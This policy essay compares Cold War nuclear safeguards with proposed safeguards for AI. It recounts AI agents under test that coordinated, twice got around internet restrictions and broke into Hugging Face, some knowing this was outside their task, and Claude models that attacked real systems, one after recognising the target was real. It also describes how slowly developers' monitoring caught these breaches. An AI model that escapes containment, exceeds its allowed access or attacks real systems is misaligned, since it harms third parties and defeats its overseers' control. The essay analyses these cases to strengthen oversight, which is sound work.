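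Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

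OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents, as the technical report that OpenAI published in August makes clear:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
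| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect their agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the system before they understood it, and the agents found other faults within a day. NORAD made a similar mistake in June 1980 when, without yet understanding its computers, it put them back into the configuration that had just produced a false alarm.

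Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, and it reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two of the three outside investigators work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment and read more than a thousand transcripts, but had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the evidence for those warnings comes from OpenAI. Since it reflects badly on the company, it is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete.

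OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a staff review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

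The three Claude models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on in all four runs.
- Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026.
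- An unreleased research model stopped after working out that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a failure to make models pursue what their developers intend. That fairly describes how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after the false instruction had stopped misleading it. The research model was the newest of the three, but its better behaviour is weak evidence of progress because the models faced different situations.

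### The reverse of the 1979 false alarm

In November 1979, data from an exercise reached NORAD's live warning screens, and officers had to avoid mistaking the simulation for a real attack. In 2026, Claude models under test made the opposite mistake: they reached live targets, taking real companies for parts of a simulation. Both mistakes are easy to make because a good simulation looks real. As Anthropic points out, a realistic target does not prove that a test has gone wrong.

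NORAD's officers dismissed the apparent attack within minutes because they were watching the screens and could check them against direct sensor data. Nobody was following the AI companies' tests closely as they ran, and those mistakes lasted much longer. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the first break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took around three months to discover its earliest breach.

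The tests were also dangerous because the companies had removed safeguards, which is necessary to measure what a model can do but leaves containment as the main protection. Similarly, the crew preparing the Soviet R-16 missile in 1960 had disabled the protections on its engine while people were still working around it.

Anthropic's problems mostly resemble inadvertent nuclear use, in which a false belief leads to a deliberate attack. Clear and correct instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented them. OpenAI's case is closer to unauthorised use. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and went ahead anyway, so better information would not have been enough to prevent it.

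### Advice that nobody really reviews

If the people who approve a program's target recommendations never reject one, the program is in effect choosing the targets, even though no commander decided to give it that role. To act as a real check, reviewers need time, information from outside the program and the freedom to refuse.

The American war with Iran in 2026 is the most prominent case in which critics suspect that this happened. In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed that American forces had used AI to help plan attacks. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and generated attack plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike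 casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven used Claude to rank targets, and that the United States hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

One building hit that day, 28 February, was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its walls. President Trump said without evidence that Iran was responsible. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. A UN-backed mission later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use,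 faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding does not establish what part AI played in the attack.

The Pentagon began its own investigation in March but had not published a report by mid-October. Officials said the investigation was continuing, while unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said the defence secretary's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the November elections. Most of what is publicly known about AI's role in the strike therefore comes from leaks and former officials, whose accounts conflict.

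Officials told Bloomberg that the investigators had blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

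Other sources blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who think the site came from a target list that analysts had built over decades. The analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. He argues that AI could have caught the error, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst did notice the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

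These accounts can all be true. People may have introduced the error years before the war, and others may then have trusted the software to catch it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence that it did not create. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff showed an unusual form of automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. The software's maker says it was not responsible for giving such warnings.

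The number of targets doesn't show that nobody reviewed them. A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each working twelve hours a day for two days, could have spent almost half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. It is also unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Such mistakes can also happen without AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

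The public evidence indicates that Minab was a deliberate attack on a misidentified building. It would also be an accidental deployment of AI if Maven had in practice selected or cleared the school without real human review. The most useful evidence would be records of whether Maven proposed the target or only passed it on from the old list, and of what the reviewers checked.

### Updates to a system already in use

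A supplier can change a program on every machine overnight, whereas a tested bomb stays much the same unless it ages or someone alters it. Suppose an air force approves a program that plans routes for unarmed drones and asks an officer before entering foreign airspace. The supplier then installs a newer model that is better at completing difficult missions but more likely to skip asking the officer when doing so would get in the way of the mission. The program now acts with more freedom than the air force decided to give it.

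The OpenAI incident is indirect evidence that small changes can matter this much. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but an update to the instructions or software could undo much of the protection without any change to the model.

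Changes to the model itself can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. An earlier version could therefore have passed a safety test that a later one would have failed. Test results apply to the version and settings that the testers used, so an owner who installs an update can't assume the results still hold.

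### How AI systems differ from nuclear weapons

An AI failure can spread through copies of a model. Every bomb of one type may have the same weak switch, but each needs its own crash or short circuit to set it off. Copies of a model can run at the same time and pass on what one has found. On 8 July, more than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the new message board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. Copies are also hard to recall. OpenAI believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible by 23 July, but it found another version six days later.

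Testing is less informative for such systems, partly because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run had independently carried that risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of revealing the problem, while a million runs would have produced about 43 breaches. The risk was in fact uneven, since four of the six breaches came from one badly set-up test, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked all six. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure in a widely used program. Warheads are also hard to test for rare failures, but engineers know to look for an unwanted explosion, whereas OpenAI's testers had not anticipated a message board.

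The developers are also private companies, which investigate their own accidents and decide what to publish. They have published sooner than Cold War governments did. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, whereas the US Air Force took more than thirteen years to answer a request for its history of the Cuban missile crisis. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside investigators' account. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months. Companies racing to release new models have an incentive to keep any resulting interruption short.

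Most AI failures do far less harm than a nuclear explosion would. Hugging Face lost credentials, some internal data and copies of four private code repositories, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The worst known breach in Anthropic's tests exposed several hundred rows of a company's database and some credentials. The harm would be much greater if a similar failure gave an AI system control of a weapon or a power grid. Developers can learn from many small failures without waiting for a catastrophe, but small failures are also easy to tolerate. In June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue after they had found the message board.

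## Safeguards from the Cold War and their equivalents for AI

Cold War engineers and officials usually added a safeguard after something had gone wrong, and each dealt with a particular failure. A coded lock, for example, does nothing about a false alarm. An AI equivalent is useful only if it blocks the same kind of failure as the original.

### Locks and second keys

Coded locks guarded against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for AI is to give the software no means of launching them. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls such barriers "firebreaks". He proposes that AI used for early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or selecting new ones once a nuclear war has begun.

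The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a research project of the same name, in which the Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab plan to draw up a menu of specific measures. They will test the measures in tabletop exercises for American forces, then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether they would also work in those countries.

A physical gap is safer than a software permission because a program has far fewer ways to get around a missing cable. OpenAI's agents twice got around software meant to keep them off the internet. But the gap only stops the machine from launching weapons itself. It doesn't stop a president from supplying the launch code if a program convinces him that missiles are on their way.

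Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that rivals could share a modern counterpart of coded locks, such as technology or methods that make the other side's AI safer without making it more capable. He admits that nobody knows how this would work technically. Making an AI system more reliable will often also make it more useful in war, whereas adding a lock to a bomb does not increase its yield.

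Two-person rules guarded against one person acting alone. They gave less protection against a shared mistake, as at Malmstrom in 1962, where all four people with launch keys sat in one room. For the same reason, two copies of an AI model would be a poor substitute for two officers. A better equivalent is a person who must approve the action and has information that did not come from the AI.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command system, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The country under attack might not be able to tell whether someone ordered the attack or a malfunction caused it.

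Automation could also remove the safeguard of having a crew aboard the aircraft or submarine that carries a nuclear weapon. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, called on nuclear powers to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. The US Air Force has indicated that its B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it. Horowitz gives the opposing argument that an uncrewed submarine could stay at sea for months, so a country with few weapons might worry less about losing them in a surprise attack. The B-59 incident supports both views, since an uncrewed submarine would have had neither Captain Savitsky nor Vasily Arkhipov aboard.

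### Independent confirmation, and time to use it

A second sensor guards against inadvertent use if it can fail independently of the first. The equivalent for AI is to let officers see some data that no model has processed. Designers know how to do this, but officers may not make good use of the data. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to report, and followed its bad advice even when completely reliable indicators contradicted it.

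Training and waiting can both help. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little once it has disappointed them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The period of too much trust is the most dangerous time to put AI into a warning centre, but a government that fears falling behind may not want to wait. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust might be useful in detecting missile attacks.

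Officers also need time to check warnings. The best Cold War remedy was forces that could survive an attack, because a president who could retaliate later did not have to act on a doubtful warning. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This change may reduce the danger from AI more than any rule about software would, because it would make false alarms less harmful, whatever their cause.

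A secure ability to retaliate could also make governments less eager to automate. Horowitz argues that a state confident in that ability has little reason to risk using unreliable AI, while one with a vulnerable arsenal, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted. AI could make arsenals more vulnerable by helping countries track each other's mobile missiles and submarines, though he doubts that it will soon make them easy to destroy.

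An AI system could also have a built-in delay before any irreversible action, but armed forces want AI largely because it is fast. The delay would make mistakes easier to catch but might also slow the response to a real attack, which is the always/never dilemma again.

### Hotlines and advance notice

Neither locks nor extra sensors help when one side misreads something the other has really done. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow made several agreements to reduce that danger:

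| Agreement | What the two governments agreed to do | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct teletype link between their capitals | A US–China channel for AI incidents, which the two agreed to set up in September 2026 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Report at once any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war; announce missile launches towards the other country | Rules on which AI incidents to report, not yet settled |
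| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Follow common rules when their ships and aircraft meet, and exchange information about incidents | An "autonomous incidents agreement", which Horowitz proposes |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines | None agreed |

Confidence-building measures are steps by which rivals share information to avoid a war that neither wants. Horowitz thinks one of them, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. In his version for AI, countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and warn each other of accidents. He concedes that outsiders can't observe how much a machine decides for itself. If a drone boat comes dangerously close to a warship, it looks the same whether an officer or an algorithm is steering. He also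 expects governments to worry that sharing information will reveal what their systems can do.

The US–China channel is further along. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue on AI, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel.

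The US and China still have to decide what to use the channel for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

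A hotline is useful only if the government calling knows what has happened. OpenAI took about nine days to link the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to report for more than a week, and the Chinese government might have blamed it in the meantime. Detecting incidents sooner inside the companies may therefore matter more than speeding up communication between governments.

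The message also has to reach the right people, and they have to believe it. Norway's notice of its research rocket in 1995 did not reach the right people. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, an AI model treated an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal, and a suspicious government might assume that its rival was doing the same.

### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states have now promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Their wording varies in ways that matter, as the texts in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* show:

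| Date | Source of the pledge | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions, which must require "positive human actions" |
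| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | US report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, "in all cases" |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | Nuclear weapons in general, where human judgement must "play a decisive role" |

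The word "informing" matters a lot. If an AI system produced all the information behind a president's order to launch, that would be compatible with the statement by Biden and Xi, because a person would still decide, and with the principle in section 1638, because people would still carry out the order. The joint paper of 2022 and the American report of 2026 seem to require more, since they also cover the information behind the decision. But neither document defines how closely a person must be involved when software sorts the sensor data.

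The wording of agreements on human control is disputed. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. According to Kimball, the original American draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the current version does not. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

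In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found "no agreed definitions, constraints, or guidelines" on using AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to implement and enforce human control.

The finding about talks may be out of date. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source,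 adds that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have held closed consultations that cover AI.

The finding about definitions still seems to hold. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Why critics want more than a human in the loop

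Keeping a human in the loop prevents a machine from launching a weapon by itself. It does much less to prevent inadvertent use, because a person can authorise a launch by mistake, as the Patriot crew did when they destroyed the British Tornado.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what human control means if leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. A president in that position would still have the authority to refuse, but might have no independent reason to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may also be unable to verify that others keep their nuclear weapons under human control.

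Kahn saw it as an advantage that the principle would require no concessions, because every nuclear power already had people in its launch process. That made it easier to sign, but a promise to continue existing practice removes none of its risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons anyway. On this view, the real dangers are arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, and the pledges address none of them directly.

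This probably underrates the pledges. Schwartz and Horowitz's research suggests that an automated threat could appeal to a country that was losing a war, and a public promise would make building such a system somewhat more awkward. Depp and Scharre, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), call China's 2024 agreement with the United States "a valuable first step". Even Kimball considers the principle necessary, and the disagreement is mainly about what should come next.

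### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

A fail-safe review is an independent check of nuclear systems for paths to accidental, unauthorised or inadvertent use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out such reviews periodically and to cover AI in them.

The Cold War record shows why the reviewers should be independent. The Air Force, for example, left the false warnings out of its own report on Falling Leaves. The reviewers also need someone with the power to act on what they find. Sixteen years passed between Sandia's 1974 warning and the ban on loading the SRAM missile on alert bombers.

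The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

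The reviewers would first have to find out where AI is used. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and allowed it to analyse large amounts of data. Tools for summarising intelligence would count too, even if they were not on any list of nuclear equipment. The reviewers would then have to trace each warning to its source, to see whether two reports that look independent have passed through the same model. They could also feed false data into a copy of the system and see whether officers noticed.

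One objection to such reviews is that AI suppliers may update their models many times between them, so a favourable result could soon no longer apply. Repeating the important tests after every update would address this, but it would be slow and expensive. Secrecy is a harder problem. Few AI experts have clearance to examine nuclear command systems, and a government would not want its enemies to read a list of the faults. It might disclose only that a review had taken place, and other countries would learn very little from that.

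In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits to confirm that they follow good practice. In his July speech, he suggested they report to a standing group of government experts from many countries. Reporting to such a group would be more convincing than a national review, but for the same reason nuclear-armed states are less likely to accept it. A government could start a national review without anyone else's agreement.

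### A ceiling on the probability of a mistaken launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, take a different approach. They want nuclear states to agree on how unlikely a mistaken launch must be, and let each state decide how to achieve it. As an example, they suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. (They use "accidental" broadly, to include a deliberate launch in response to false data.)

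The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators originally specified which safety features a reactor must have. From the 1970s they also estimated how likely each chain of failures was, and by 1986 they had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulators explain the approach with the example of a skydiving rule, which could require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet but let the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

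To apply this to nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with one fault and follows what could happen next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a non-existent attack once a year:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Automatic checks fail to catch the error | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officers comparing the report with sensor data also miss it | 1 in 100 |
| Leaders who believe the report order a launch | 1 in 100 |
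| All three | 1 in 10,000,000 |

This fault alone would use up the whole allowance. Analysts would have to add the risk from every other fault they could think of, and if the total were too high, the state would have to strengthen its checks or remove the AI from some tasks.

No country could verify the ceiling of one in 10 million per year by waiting, because reaching 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without a mistaken launch. The event tree makes the problem look easier by dividing it into steps that people can test. At the same confidence level, about 300 trials without a miss would show that officers miss fewer than one false report in 100, and about 3,000 would show that the automatic checks miss fewer than one in 1,000.

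But multiplying the results is valid only if the steps fail independently. Suppose one false report in 100,000 comes from a fault, such as a hacked data feed, that defeats all the checks and convinces the leaders. This alone would raise the risk to one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the ceiling, and the separate tests would probably never reveal it. Engineers can run millions of simulations of the software, but they can't do the same for how frightened officers and presidents would behave. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The probability of a successful hack is also harder to estimate than that of a valve wearing out, because a hacker looks for the weakest point.

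Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak on human error and organisational culture, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. The danger is that officials would believe the resulting number anyway, much as they trusted reassuring estimates before the Goldsboro crash.

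The Pentagon's numerical limits of 1968 are a more encouraging precedent. It was difficult to show that existing weapons met them, and this led Sandia's engineers to develop strong links and weak links. A limit for AI could be useful in the same way if it led designers to keep AI out of any task where they could not estimate the consequences of a mistake.

The proposed ceiling may also be far below the risk that already exists between the United States and Russia without any AI. Barrett and colleagues' estimates of the yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm are very uncertain, but even the low end of their main range, 0.02%, is 2,000 times the ceiling.

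Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is easier to test. Analysts could estimate the risk from the same command system with and without a particular AI tool, using the same assumptions. Many errors in those assumptions would affect both estimates, so comparing them could be informative even if neither was accurate, although the comparison would still miss faults that nobody had imagined.

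Saltini and Pan object that fixed rules about AI are very difficult to verify because software is intangible, but rival governments would find a calculated probability even harder to verify. Inspectors would need to see the secret software, the test results and the assumptions, and a later update could make all of them obsolete. They might at least be able to check whether a cable connects a warning computer to the launch system, if a government gave them access.
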